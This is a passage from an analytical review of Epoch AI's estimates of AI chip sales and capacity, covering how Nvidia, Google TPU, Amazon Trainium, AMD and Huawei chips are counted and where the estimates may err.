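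| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | Compute $60.4 billion, networking $14.8 billion |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | Hyperscale $48.7 billion, others $40.3 billion |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | Hyperscale $60.1 billion, others $47.5 billion |

The July division comes from Fortune (2026) and the October one from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Knowing who bought the equipment helps to estimate who owns the chips, but it does not separate chips from networking equipment. Without a compute figure, Epoch would have to estimate one, and compute's past share of revenue is an uncertain guide. That share fell from about 87% of data center revenue to 80% in the year to April 2026, as networking sales tripled. At 80%, compute revenue in the October quarter would be about $86 billion. At 75%, it would be $81 billion, and the model's chip count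 would be about 6% lower.

Nvidia's compute revenue also includes ordinary processors (CPUs). This caused little error while Nvidia sold most of its CPUs in the same racks as its AI chips, because the price per chip included their cost. Nvidia now also sells its Vera CPU separately, and it said in its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue for the year. Unless Epoch subtracts the separate sales, its formula will count them as AI chip sales and overstate the number of AI chips Nvidia sold.

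Rubin chips first appeared in Nvidia's results in the October quarter, when production shipments of the Vera Rubin platform began. Nvidia reported nearly $20 billion in revenue from the platform that quarter but not the number of chips. The platform combines seven kinds of chip, so not all of the revenue is for GPUs. If it were, it would imply about 400,000 Rubins at $50,000 each, or about 308,000 at $65,000.

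Outside forecasts of the chip mix are uncertain too. In April, TrendForce (2026) predicted that Rubin would make up 22% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026, down from an earlier forecast of 29%. It expected Blackwell to make up more than 70% and Hopper 7%. Rubin's production shipments didn't begin until the October quarter, when it brought in about 19% of data center revenue, so 22% for the whole year now looks too high.

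Epoch had expected Nvidia to sell H200s in China in 2026. The US government approved licenses for the sales, but by May Nvidia had earned nothing from them. Nvidia also left compute revenue from China out of its forecasts in May, August and November.

Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honor existing orders, but it plans new prices for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If those prices take effect, Epoch would have to revise its price ranges even for chips already on sale.

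Nvidia's newer statements about total sales are mostly in dollars. For example, it expects $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin revenue from 2025 through 2027. In May, it said Amazon's cloud division would add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs starting this year, but that is one customer's plan, and Nvidia did not specify whether it was counting chips or dies. Neither figure is as useful for checking the model as the totals from October 2025.

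## How Google's chips are counted

Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys. Its supplier, Broadcom, reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter, so Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from Google and divides it by an estimated price:

number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × the fraction from custom accelerators × Google's share of that fraction ÷ the average price of a TPU

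A custom accelerator is an AI chip designed for one customer, and Broadcom makes them for several companies. Only the first number in the formula comes directly from a financial report. Epoch then divides the total among TPU versions. This step affects the estimate of Google's capacity most, because a dollar spent on a recent TPU buys up to three times as much capacity as one spent on the previous version.

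### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was almost exactly $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended on 2 November. That includes networking chips. Broadcom said that custom accelerators made up 65% of the total in its third quarter, much as in 2024, so Epoch applies 65% to the whole year. It then assigns about 90% of the accelerator revenue to Google:

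$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.90 = $11.7 billion, or about $12 billion

The 90% is the weakest number here, because Broadcom does not disclose what each customer pays. Epoch extrapolated it from outside estimates. One was a forecast by the bank HSBC that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, when Broadcom would be producing more chips for other companies. If Google's share in 2025 was 80%, Google spent $10.4 billion and received 11% fewer TPUs than Epoch estimates.

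The evidence for 2024 is better. Broadcom's main custom-chip customers that year were Google and Meta. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed its payments to Broadcom, which were about $987 million. Broadcom's accelerator revenue was $8 billion to $8.5 billion, so subtracting Meta's payments leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's total capital spending rose by roughly 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending rose at the same rate, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts estimate $11 billion to $13 billion, so this figure is probably close.

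### What Google pays for a TPU

Google's price per TPU is also secret. Epoch estimates what each version costs Broadcom to produce and then adds Broadcom's profit. The production cost has four parts:

- The logic die. TSMC cuts many dies from one silicon wafer and some of them don't work, so the cost of a good die depends on the price of the wafer, the size of the die and the fraction that work.
- High-bandwidth memory, priced by generation and capacity.
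- Advanced packaging, the process by which TSMC joins the die and the memory into one unit.
- Auxiliary parts and work, such as power delivery hardware, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

Epoch leaves out networking equipment because Broadcom doesn't count it as accelerator revenue.

For the TPU v7, also called Ironwood, these parts add up to between $4,600 and $5,500. Memory is probably the largest cost. The chip has 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), which would cost about $2,900 at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch used for Nvidia's B300.

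Broadcom's gross margin is the fraction of the price left after production costs, so:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch puts the margin between 50% and 65%. At the midpoints of the two ranges, a cost of $5,050 and a margin of 57.5%, a v7 would sell for $5,050 ÷ 0.425, or about $11,900. Epoch's median is $12,000.

The evidence on Broadcom's margin on custom chips comes mostly from Tan's remarks to investors. In early 2024 he said these chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%. In 2025, Broadcom repeatedly said the chips earned less than that, and UBS estimated 55%. On a call about the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin had fallen to between 45% and 50%, and his answer implied about 60% to 65%. Epoch kept the range it had used in You, Somala and Edelman's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025), which did not yet include that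 exchange.

Changing the assumed margin changes the count of every TPU version. If Broadcom earned 50% on all TPUs instead of 57.5%, the same spending would have bought 18% more chips. Google's share of the stock at the end of September 2025 would then be about 19% instead of 16.9%, and Nvidia's would be about 63%. At a 65% margin, Google's share would be about 14% and Nvidia's about 66%.

| TPU version | Production cost (US dollars) | Price to Google (US dollars) | Median price (US dollars) | Capacity per $1 billion (H100e) |
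|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 700–1,100 | 1,700–3,200 | 2,300 | 30,000 |
| v4 | 1,100–1,500 | 2,700–4,500 | 3,400 | 41,000 |
| v5e | 950–1,400 | 2,000–3,500 | 2,700 | 74,000 |
| v5p | 2,300–2,900 | 5,000–7,600 | 6,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | 1,600–1,900 | 3,400–5,000 | 4,100 | 226,000 |
| v7 | 4,600–5,500 | 9,800–14,700 | 12,000 | 194,000 |

The last column combines the median prices with the H100e ratios in the January table. The v6e is the best value, and it costs only about $1,400 more than the v5e it replaced. Google's estimated capacity therefore depends heavily on when it switched from the v5e to the v6e.

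### Which versions Google bought

Nvidia and AMD usually sell an old chip and its successor side by side for several quarters. TPU production switches faster, according to the experts Epoch consulted, with little overlap between successive versions on the same production line. One line makes cheaper chips intended mainly for inference (v4i, v4, v5e and v6e), and the other makes chips with more memory for training (v5p and v7).

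Google's product announcements help to date the switches to new TPUs. A new TPU enters production before or around the time Google offers customers a preview. Large-scale production of the v5e began several months before its August 2023 preview.

The January table shows the change from the v5e to the v6e:

| Quarter | v5e (thousands) | v5p (thousands) | v6e (thousands) | v7 (thousands) | Capacity (thousand H100e) |
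|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 358 | 160 | 40 | 0 | 183 |
| October–December 2024 | 301 | 134 | 173 | 0 | 283 |
| January–March 2025 | 96 | 96 | 405 | 0 | 440 |
| April–June 2025 | 0 | 32 | 659 | 0 | 627 |
| July–September 2025 | 0 | 0 | 729 | 51 | 796 |

Between the first and last rows, the number of TPUs per quarter rose by 40%, while their capacity more than quadrupled. Most of Google's growth in these figures therefore comes from Epoch's assumptions about TPU versions rather than from higher spending.

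The switch was probably sharper than the table shows. Broadcom's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over that quarter, as it does for Nvidia. The 96,000 v5e chips counted in early 2025 all come from a fiscal quarter that began in November 2024, so Broadcom may have delivered them before the new year.

The v5p figures are harder to explain, because Epoch's written method assumes that v5p production stayed roughly constant through fiscal 2025, but in the table it falls to zero by July. If Google bought another 100,000 v5p chips that summer, it had about $600 million less to spend on v6e chips, and its capacity for the quarter would be about 90,000 H100e (11%) lower.

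### How Epoch gets its intervals

Spending, production costs, margins and the version mix are uncertain, so Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

In one draw for July to September 2025, Google might spend $3.5 billion on TPUs, of which 7% are v7 chips and the rest v6e, at $4,500 per v6e and $11,000 per v7. The average price is then 0.93 × $4,500 + 0.07 × $11,000 = $4,955, so Google would have received about 706,000 TPUs, made up of 657,000 v6e and 49,000 v7 chips. Another draw might combine spending of $3.7 billion, a v7 share of 5%, and prices of $3,800 and $13,000, which gives 825,000 v6e and 43,000 v7 chips.

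After thousands of draws, Epoch takes the median as its central estimate and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its 90% interval. For the third quarter of 2025, that interval is 563,000 to 921,000 for v6e chips and 24,000 to 78,000 for v7 chips. The v7 interval is much wider in relative terms because the chip had just entered production and Epoch could do little more than guess its share of the mix.

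The price ranges are fairly narrow because a draw rarely combines the lowest cost with the lowest margin, or the highest cost with the highest margin. For the v7, those combinations give prices of $9,200 and $15,700, while Epoch's range is $9,800 to $14,700.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty Epoch put into the model. If the experts were wrong about when a version entered production, thousands of draws around the wrong date would not reveal the mistake. Epoch AI's dataset on chip components builds on these counts, and its *FAQ* warns that errors in the product mix carry over into the dataset's results.

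### Testing the v7 price

One semiconductor research firm estimated prices of $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, almost the same as Epoch's estimates for these older versions. For the v7, however, the firm estimated $8,000, a third less than Epoch's $12,000. At that price, the same spending would have bought 50% more v7 chips.

This would have made little difference in 2025. Increasing the number of v7 chips in the January table by 50% would add about 60,000 H100e, or 7.5%, to Google's capacity in the third quarter. Its share of the stock at the end of September would rise only from 16.9% to 17.2%. The price matters far more in 2026, after the v7 went from a small part of TPU production to most of it.

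The $8,000 estimate is probably too low. With Epoch's production cost of about $5,050, it would leave Broadcom only a 37% margin, well below the 45% to 50% that Tan rejected. Broadcom could earn 55% at that price only if a v7 cost $3,600 to make. The firm's estimate was for a chip then called the v6p, so it may date from before the design and price were final. Other estimates are closer to Epoch's. The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. In February 2026, UBS put the average price of a TPU between $10,500 and $15,000, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom's AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare*.

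### The January 2026 revision

Epoch AI revised its TPU model three weeks after releasing the database, following feedback from experts. The revision raised its estimates of total TPU capacity by 36%, the number of TPUs by only 5.28%, and their total cost by 2.73%.

The cost barely changed because Broadcom's revenue limits how much Google can have spent, but Epoch changed how it divided that spending among TPU versions. It assumed that production moved to each new version more quickly, with the v6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025 and the v5e gone by the end of 2024. It also moved the start of the v6e back to the third quarter of 2024 and increased the v5p's share of that year's production. The average TPU in the new estimate had about 29% more capacity than in the old one.

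Epoch also lowered its range for Broadcom's margin, from 65–75% to 55–70% for fiscal 2023 and from 50–70% to 50–65% for later years. Lower margins mean lower prices, which helps explain the small rise in the number of chips.

The revision shows how much the estimate depends on expert opinion. A round of feedback raised Google's entire total by 36%, even though the interval for v6e chips in the third quarter of 2025 extends only 26% above the central estimate. Epoch says it has little information on the version mix from Google or the press and relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. Its code is public, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they cannot check those conversations.

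### TPUs sold to other companies

All the TPUs in the January table went to Google. Its rentals to outside customers do not affect the count, since Google had bought those chips from Broadcom. Google began selling TPUs directly in 2026. It now sells TPU systems for customers' own data centers and through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

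A TPU that Anthropic buys still counts toward Google's share as the chip's designer. As of April 2026, Epoch AI also assigned every TPU to Google in its separate data on chip owners, and planned to revisit this once outside sales began.

The method of counting has to change, though, because Google's payments to Broadcom no longer cover all TPUs. Anthropic overtook Google as Broadcom's largest customer in the quarter from May to July 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕*, a Japanese article on Broadcom's results. Broadcom shipped large numbers of v7 chips to both companies, and counting only Google's purchases would probably have missed more than half of the TPUs that quarter. In July, Epoch said that direct deliveries to other customers would likely begin in 2026, but it did not explain how it would count them.

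Mint reported two orders by Anthropic totaling $21 billion. On Broadcom's June call, Tan said Broadcom was providing Anthropic with over one gigawatt of TPU-based computing in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. If the gigawatt refers to the whole data center, about half of it would go to the chips, enough for about 520,000 v7s at 960 watts each, or 1.2 million H100e. That would be over 40% of the TPU capacity in the January table through September 2025.

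Google's sales figures would be a poor substitute for Broadcom's. Google first included TPU hardware sales in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (a Russian report on Google's chip business). But customers buy complete systems, which cost much more than the chips in them. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of these systems in 2027 for $84 billion. Even if v7 chips used all of that power, the price would be about $25,000 per chip, twice what Epoch thinks Broadcom charges. Adding Google's sales to Broadcom's could also count the same chip twice, when Google buys it and again when Google resells it.

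### Broadcom's 2026 results

Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $8.4 billion in the quarter that ended around the start of February 2026. By the May-to-July quarter, it had doubled to $16.7 billion, and Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter. Custom accelerators made up 73% of the May-to-July revenue, or about $12.2 billion, which is roughly what Google spent on TPUs in all of fiscal 2025.

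Epoch has extended its estimates with 2026 data. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their total capacity grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were more powerful. The title refers to Broadcom's shipments rather than Google's purchases, which suggests that the count includes chips for Anthropic.

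The January table lists almost the same number of TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, 781,000, but with only 0.8 million H100e. Google's chips thus supplied 2.5 times as much capacity as a year earlier with hardly any increase in units. The average of 2.5 H100e per chip is slightly higher than the v7's 2.33. Rounding could explain the difference, and so could the next version, the v8i, which Toyo Keizai reported Broadcom had begun shipping to Google.

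The new count fits Epoch's prices reasonably well. Dividing all of Broadcom's accelerator revenue for May through July by 800,000 chips gives about $15,200 per chip. The price of a TPU must be lower, since some of that revenue came from other customers' chips, including OpenAI's first chip. The comparison is rough because the 800,000 count may cover a slightly different three-month period.

UBS expected many more chips, forecasting in February that Broadcom would ship 3.7 million TPUs in 2026. Epoch's figures imply about 1.3 million for the second and third quarters together, so the other two quarters would have to supply 2.4 million to match that forecast. But UBS's forecast of $60 billion for Broadcom's AI revenue that year is close to the figure of about $58 billion that Broadcom's results and latest forecast imply. Either UBS assumed too many chips for that revenue, or Epoch's prices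 for 2026 are too high and Google's share is larger than Epoch estimates.

Using Broadcom's revenue also assumes that Broadcom supplies every TPU. GO Markets, a trading firm, wrote that the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek designs the inference version of the eighth generation. If MediaTek sells those chips to Google, they would not appear in Broadcom's revenue, and Epoch would have to count them separately. However, GO Markets' account is hard to reconcile with Toyo Keizai's report that Broadcom is already shipping the inference version, the v8i.

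## How Amazon's chips are counted, and why the figure was cut

Epoch AI could estimate Google's purchases because Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips. No company reports comparable revenue for Amazon's chips. Amazon develops them largely in-house, through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it acquired. The outside firms that help with the design, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from this work than Broadcom earns from Google's TPUs.

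In March 2026, Epoch cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025 from 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had first worked backward from the size of two data center sites, but switched to a figure that Amazon had disclosed. The cut moved Amazon from a clear third place among chip designers to roughly level with AMD, and probably slightly behind.

### The January estimate

Anthropic is by far the largest user of Trainium2. Amazon built two very large data centers for it under the name Project Rainier, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in the Canton and Madison area of Mississippi. Epoch tracks both sites using satellite data and Amazon's statements. It estimated that they had 750,000 Trainium2 chips in June 2025 and would have about 1.3 million by 9 January 2026, including 1 million in New Carlisle.

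To get from there to a total, Epoch needed to know what fraction of all Trainium2 chips was at these sites. The fraction had to be well below 100%, because Amazon also used Trainium for its own services and Anthropic already had some Trainium capacity before most of Rainier existed. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's capacity in early 2025 was about 15% of what it had at the end of the year.

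Other evidence suggested that the fraction was large. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after Rainier began coming online, so 60% of that quarter's revenue was new. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside customer and used more Trainium2 capacity than Amazon did.

You and colleagues settled on a range of 2 million to 3 million chips. Their central estimate of 2.5 million implies that the two sites had about 52% of the total:

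1.3 million ÷ 0.52 = 2.5 million

In a note in its January table, Epoch AI described itself as "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. One piece of evidence suggested a lower total. In early 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast production of 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. Since Rainier alone seemed to have 1.3 million, You and colleagues thought the forecast was too low and used it only as a reason to doubt much higher totals, such as 4 million.

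### What Amazon disclosed

On 5 February 2026, Amazon (2026) described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed" in its fourth-quarter 2025 results. Epoch AI adopted this figure on 23 March.

Amazon said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, so the figure is a minimum. Epoch AI reasons that Amazon would have given a higher number if the total had reached 1.5 million.

"Landed" could mean that the chips had been delivered or were already running. Epoch tries to count delivered chips, so if Amazon meant running chips, 1.4 million is too low. Epoch thinks "fully subscribed" suggests running chips. But in its next quarterly report, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had "landed" more than 2.1 million AI chips of all kinds over the past 12 months, which sounds more like delivered chips.

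It is also unclear what date the 1.4 million figure refers to. It appeared outside the quarterly accounts, so it probably covers chips up to 5 February, not 31 December, which would make it too high for the end of 2025. At the rate Epoch estimates for late 2025, Amazon would have received about 125,000 Trainium2 chips in the five weeks between those dates, or 9% of the 1.4 million.

These two possible errors would push the estimate in opposite directions, so Epoch kept it at 1.4 million for the end of 2025, with an uncertainty of perhaps 10%. That gives a range of about 1.26 million to 1.54 million, far below the total of more than 2 million that Epoch had been relatively confident in.

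### What went wrong in January

The January estimate included chips that Amazon had only planned to install. Amazon had said New Carlisle would have 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and You and colleagues assumed that the company had at least bought them. Epoch now estimates New Carlisle had about 714,000 in late December and the Mississippi site about 320,000, for a total of 1.03 million instead of 1.3 million.

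The assumed fraction was also too low. If the two sites had 1.03 million of Amazon's 1.4 million chips, they had 74% of the total. Correcting only the site count would have lowered the January estimate to about 2 million, so each mistake accounts for roughly half of the excess.

The new site count may still be too high. The February release put Project Rainier at "500,000+" Trainium2 chips, and Amazon often uses that name for New Carlisle alone. The number may have been out of date, since Amazon had already reported nearly 500,000 chips there in October. But if it was current, the two sites had about 820,000 chips, or 59% of the total. The assumption that they had about half would then have been fairly accurate, and most of the error would have come from counting planned chips.

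Epoch's revised timeline points the same way. The table below compares it with the January version.

| Period | Trainium2, January estimate | Trainium2, March estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 850,000 | 450,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,150,000 | 650,000 |
| Total | 2,500,000 | 1,400,000 |

In the March version, Amazon had received 750,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of June 2025. Epoch thinks the two Rainier sites had exactly that many by then, which leaves none for Amazon's own services or for the capacity Anthropic had before Rainier. Either the sites had fewer chips, or Amazon received more of its chips before July than the timeline shows.

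Epoch based the timeline on a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production. The chart shows about four times as much Trainium2 production in 2025 as in 2024, with 40% to 45% of the 2025 chips made in the first half of the year. The quarterly figures are rough, partly because chips are produced before they are delivered. The January table was rougher because it spread the 2024 chips evenly over the year. It therefore lists 125,000 Trainium2 chips for the first quarter of 2024, although Amazon launched the chip late that year.

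Epoch also published a new version of the site-based calculation that doesn't use Amazon's disclosure. For this version, Epoch assumed that Rainier had 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2. The result is 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is inside the interval but near the bottom.

This model's central site count gives 1.4 million only if both fractions are high, for example 85% and 87%. That would leave about 180,000 Trainium2 chips for everyone except Anthropic. This seems low, because Amazon says Trainium2 powers most of the inference on Bedrock, a service through which more than 100,000 companies use AI models. Fewer chips at the Rainier sites would also resolve this problem.

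The revised timeline has 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, which matches the low end of the Morgan Stanley forecast that Epoch had discounted.

Amazon's next quarterly report also fits the lower estimate better. Amazon said that more than half of the 2.1 million AI chips it received in the 12 months to March 2026 were Trainium. The January table lists 1.575 million Trainium2 chips for April through December 2025, which would be 75% of that total, a share Amazon probably wouldn't have described as "more than half". The revised timeline lists about 875,000 for the same nine months, assuming half of the chips it lists for the first half of 2025 arrived after March.

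### The effect on Amazon's rank

The table below shows Amazon's total capacity at the end of 2025 before and after the cut. Each total is the sum of Amazon's chips multiplied by their speed ratios in the January table, which are 0.674 H100e for a Trainium2 and 0.192 for the older chips.

| | January table | After the March cut |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips | 2,500,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Trainium2 capacity (H100e) | 1,685,000 | 944,000 |
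| Trainium1 and Inferentia chips | 1,000,000 | 200,000–1,000,000 |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia capacity (H100e) | 192,000 | 38,000–192,000 |
| Amazon's total capacity (H100e) | 1,877,000 | 982,000–1,136,000 |

AMD had sold about 1.02 million H100e by the end of September 2025, according to the January table. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic comparing chip designers, puts AMD's fourth-quarter shipments at 226,000 H100e, which would bring its total to about 1.24 million. Amazon's 1.0 million to 1.1 million is below that, whereas in the January table Amazon was well ahead of AMD.

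Voronoi's figure for Amazon in the fourth quarter is 221,000 H100e, almost the same as AMD's. That equals about 328,000 Trainium2 chips, roughly half of the 650,000 in Epoch's revised estimate for the second half of the year. The graphic therefore probably uses the revised data.

The ranking of Amazon and AMD is uncertain. If Amazon had 10% more Trainium2 chips than it disclosed and the high estimate of its older chips is right, its total would be 1.23 million H100e, level with AMD's, which is also an estimate.

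Epoch's statement that Google and Amazon make up "much of the remainder" after Nvidia is still true, but mainly because of Google. With the revised Trainium timeline, the two companies had about 70% of non-Nvidia capacity at the end of September 2025, down from 73% before the revision. Google alone had about 53%. AMD had 19% to 20% and Amazon 15% to 17%, so there is no longer a good reason to name Amazon and leave out AMD.

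Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates the total capacity of Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Even the low end is more than the combined capacity of AMD's and Amazon's chips.

The cut lowers Amazon's share of the stock at the end of September from 9.0% to between 5% and 6%, and raises Nvidia's from 64.5% to about 67%.

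### Older chips and Trainium3

Epoch AI says it has low confidence in the Amazon figures because the evidence is indirect and analyst coverage of Trainium is limited. It considered the large data centers a "robust floor", or reliable minimum, for the number of chips. But the January minimum of 1.3 million was about a quarter higher than Epoch's later count.

Amazon's disclosure makes the total for Trainium2 around the end of 2025 much more reliable. It does not cover the older chips or Trainium2's successor, Trainium3.

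Estimates for the older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, conflict. In SemiAnalysis' chart, their production in 2024 equals about 14% of all Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025, which implies about 200,000 chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, which leaves 1 million older chips after subtracting 300,000 Trainium2 chips. Omdia did not publish a breakdown, so it may have assumed many more Trainium2 chips and fewer old ones. Amazon was using the older chips on a large scale, since its shopping chatbot, Rufus, ran on 80,000 Trainium1 chips in the summer of 2024.

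Epoch uses the whole range from 200,000 to 1 million older chips and argues that the uncertainty matters little because these chips are so slow. They make up about 4% of Amazon's capacity at the low end and 17% at the high end. The argument is fair for the world total, but the two ends differ by 154,000 H100e, which is about as large as the gap between Amazon and AMD.

Epoch left out Trainium3. The chip became generally available in December 2025, and two months later Amazon said only that the chip was running customers' workloads and that demand was strong. The best public number was Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. Epoch considered this too uncertain to use, partly because the forecast counts chips at the packaging stage, before delivery.

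Amazon probably received far fewer than the full 180,000 chips by the end of 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in October that larger volumes would come at the beginning of 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). If all 180,000 had arrived by the end of 2025, and each was twice as fast as a Trainium2, they would have added about 240,000 H100e, enough for Amazon to match or pass AMD.

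The omission of Trainium3 matters more with each quarter of 2026. Epoch's methodology still had no estimate for the chip in July, and its changelog in June had no Amazon entry after the March cut.

Amazon's statements give only a rough minimum for the number of Trainium chips it added in the first quarter of 2026. More than half of the 2.1 million chips it reported for April 2025 through March 2026 were Trainium, which means at least 1.05 million. Subtracting the 875,000 that Epoch's revised timeline implies for 2025 leaves at least 175,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Those chips would add 118,000 H100e if they were all Trainium2, or 236,000 if they were all Trainium3 and twice as fast. AMD sold about 226,000 H100e in the previous quarter, so this minimum does not show that Amazon was catching up with AMD.

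Amazon's revenue figures suggest faster growth. In February, it reported a combined annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Its custom chips business has since passed $25 billion, according to Schultz in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*. But these figures can't be converted into a number of new Trainium chips, because they include Graviton and because rental income comes from every chip in service, including those delivered in earlier years.

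In October 2026, Jassy again called demand for Trainium "strong" and said Amazon intended to make the chips more broadly available in late 2027, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). Amazon may have regained third place by now, but only if it has added 100,000 to 260,000 more H100e than AMD since the end of 2025. Jassy's statements do not establish that it has.

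## How AMD, Huawei and Cambricon are counted, and which chips are left out

AMD and Huawei together supplied less than a tenth of the capacity in Epoch AI's January table, so even a large error in either count would change Nvidia's share by only one or two percentage points. The chips Epoch does not count are a bigger concern, because enough of them could lower Nvidia's share to below 60%.

### AMD

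As with Nvidia, Epoch divides revenue by price, but the revenue from AMD's Instinct AI chips is harder to find. AMD's data center revenue also includes its general-purpose EPYC server processors, and the company rarely reports the two separately.

Epoch AI relies mainly on AMD's statements that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that quarterly revenue from the MI300 series first passed $1 billion between April and June of that year. Epoch filled in the other quarters of 2024 by assuming that Instinct's share of data center revenue rose steadily. The last column below adds up AMD's rows in the January table.

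| Quarter | Data center revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $2.34 billion | about 30% | about $0.7 billion | 55,000 |
| April–June 2024 | $2.83 billion | about 36% | over $1 billion | 118,000 |
| July–September 2024 | $3.55 billion | about 42% | about $1.5 billion | 169,000 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.86 billion | about 47% | about $1.8 billion | 205,000 |
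| January–March 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion | 160,000 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion | 105,000 |
| July–September 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion | 203,000 |

Epoch has no comparable annual figure for 2025, so its estimates for that year are less certain. It attributes the dip in early 2025 to weak demand for AMD's MI325X, which competed with Nvidia's B200, and to US export controls. In April the controls blocked the MI308, a version of the MI300X for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge as a result.

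Sales recovered in the third quarter with the MI350 series, which AMD launched ahead of schedule. At the January table's prices, the new series made up 58% of AMD's AI chip sales that quarter. Its chips are almost twice as fast as the MI300X, so AMD sold about as much capacity as in the last quarter of 2024 with a third fewer chips.

The size of the recovery is uncertain. Epoch's methodology puts Instinct at 35% to 50% of data center revenue for that quarter in its text, but at 40% to 53% in its table. The midpoints differ by about $170 million, or 9% of that quarter's AMD AI chip sales.

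Prices could cause a larger error. The MI300X accounts for 65% of AMD's capacity in the January table. Epoch puts its price between $10,000 and $15,000, and the table uses $12,500. The bank Citi estimated that Microsoft pays about $10,000. If every buyer paid $10,000, AMD would have sold about a quarter more of these chips than the table implies, and Nvidia's share of the stock would fall from 64.5% to 63.8%.

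The count of the MI300A, a chip mainly for scientific computing, also looks too high. Epoch AI says that El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, has 44,500 of them, and that most arrived in mid-2024, after which sales declined. But its January table lists 114,000 and puts the peak in the last quarter of 2024. Other buyers may account for some of the difference. If the revenue attributed to the remaining chips actually came from MI300X sales, AMD's capacity would be only about 2% lower.

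Epoch's table omits the MI308, and Epoch says it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped many. The research firm IDC estimated that AMD shipped about 160,000 AI cards in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). That is about half as many as the 313,000 AMD chips in Epoch's table for the whole world from January to September. If most of the cards were MI308s, Epoch has credited their revenue to other, probably faster, chips and overstated AMD's capacity. But IDC may also be counting cheaper cards that Epoch leaves out.

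### Huawei

Epoch AI chose designers to cover partly by sales volume and partly for geographic diversity, which helps explain why it included Huawei from the start. It counts Huawei's chips by combining outside estimates for the two main models, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C.

Most of the estimates for 2024 are close. The Chinese news site 36kr reported about 400,000 Huawei 910Bs, and SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein each estimated 450,000, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Epoch uses 400,000, plus SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 910Cs.

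The estimates for 2025 conflict much more. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascends, most of them 910Cs. Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the two models. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that the bank Mizuho also forecast 700,000, including the older 910A. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascends in total. The last column below applies the speed ratios from Epoch's January table to the main estimates.

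| Source | 910B | 910C | Total | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 552,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 386,000 |
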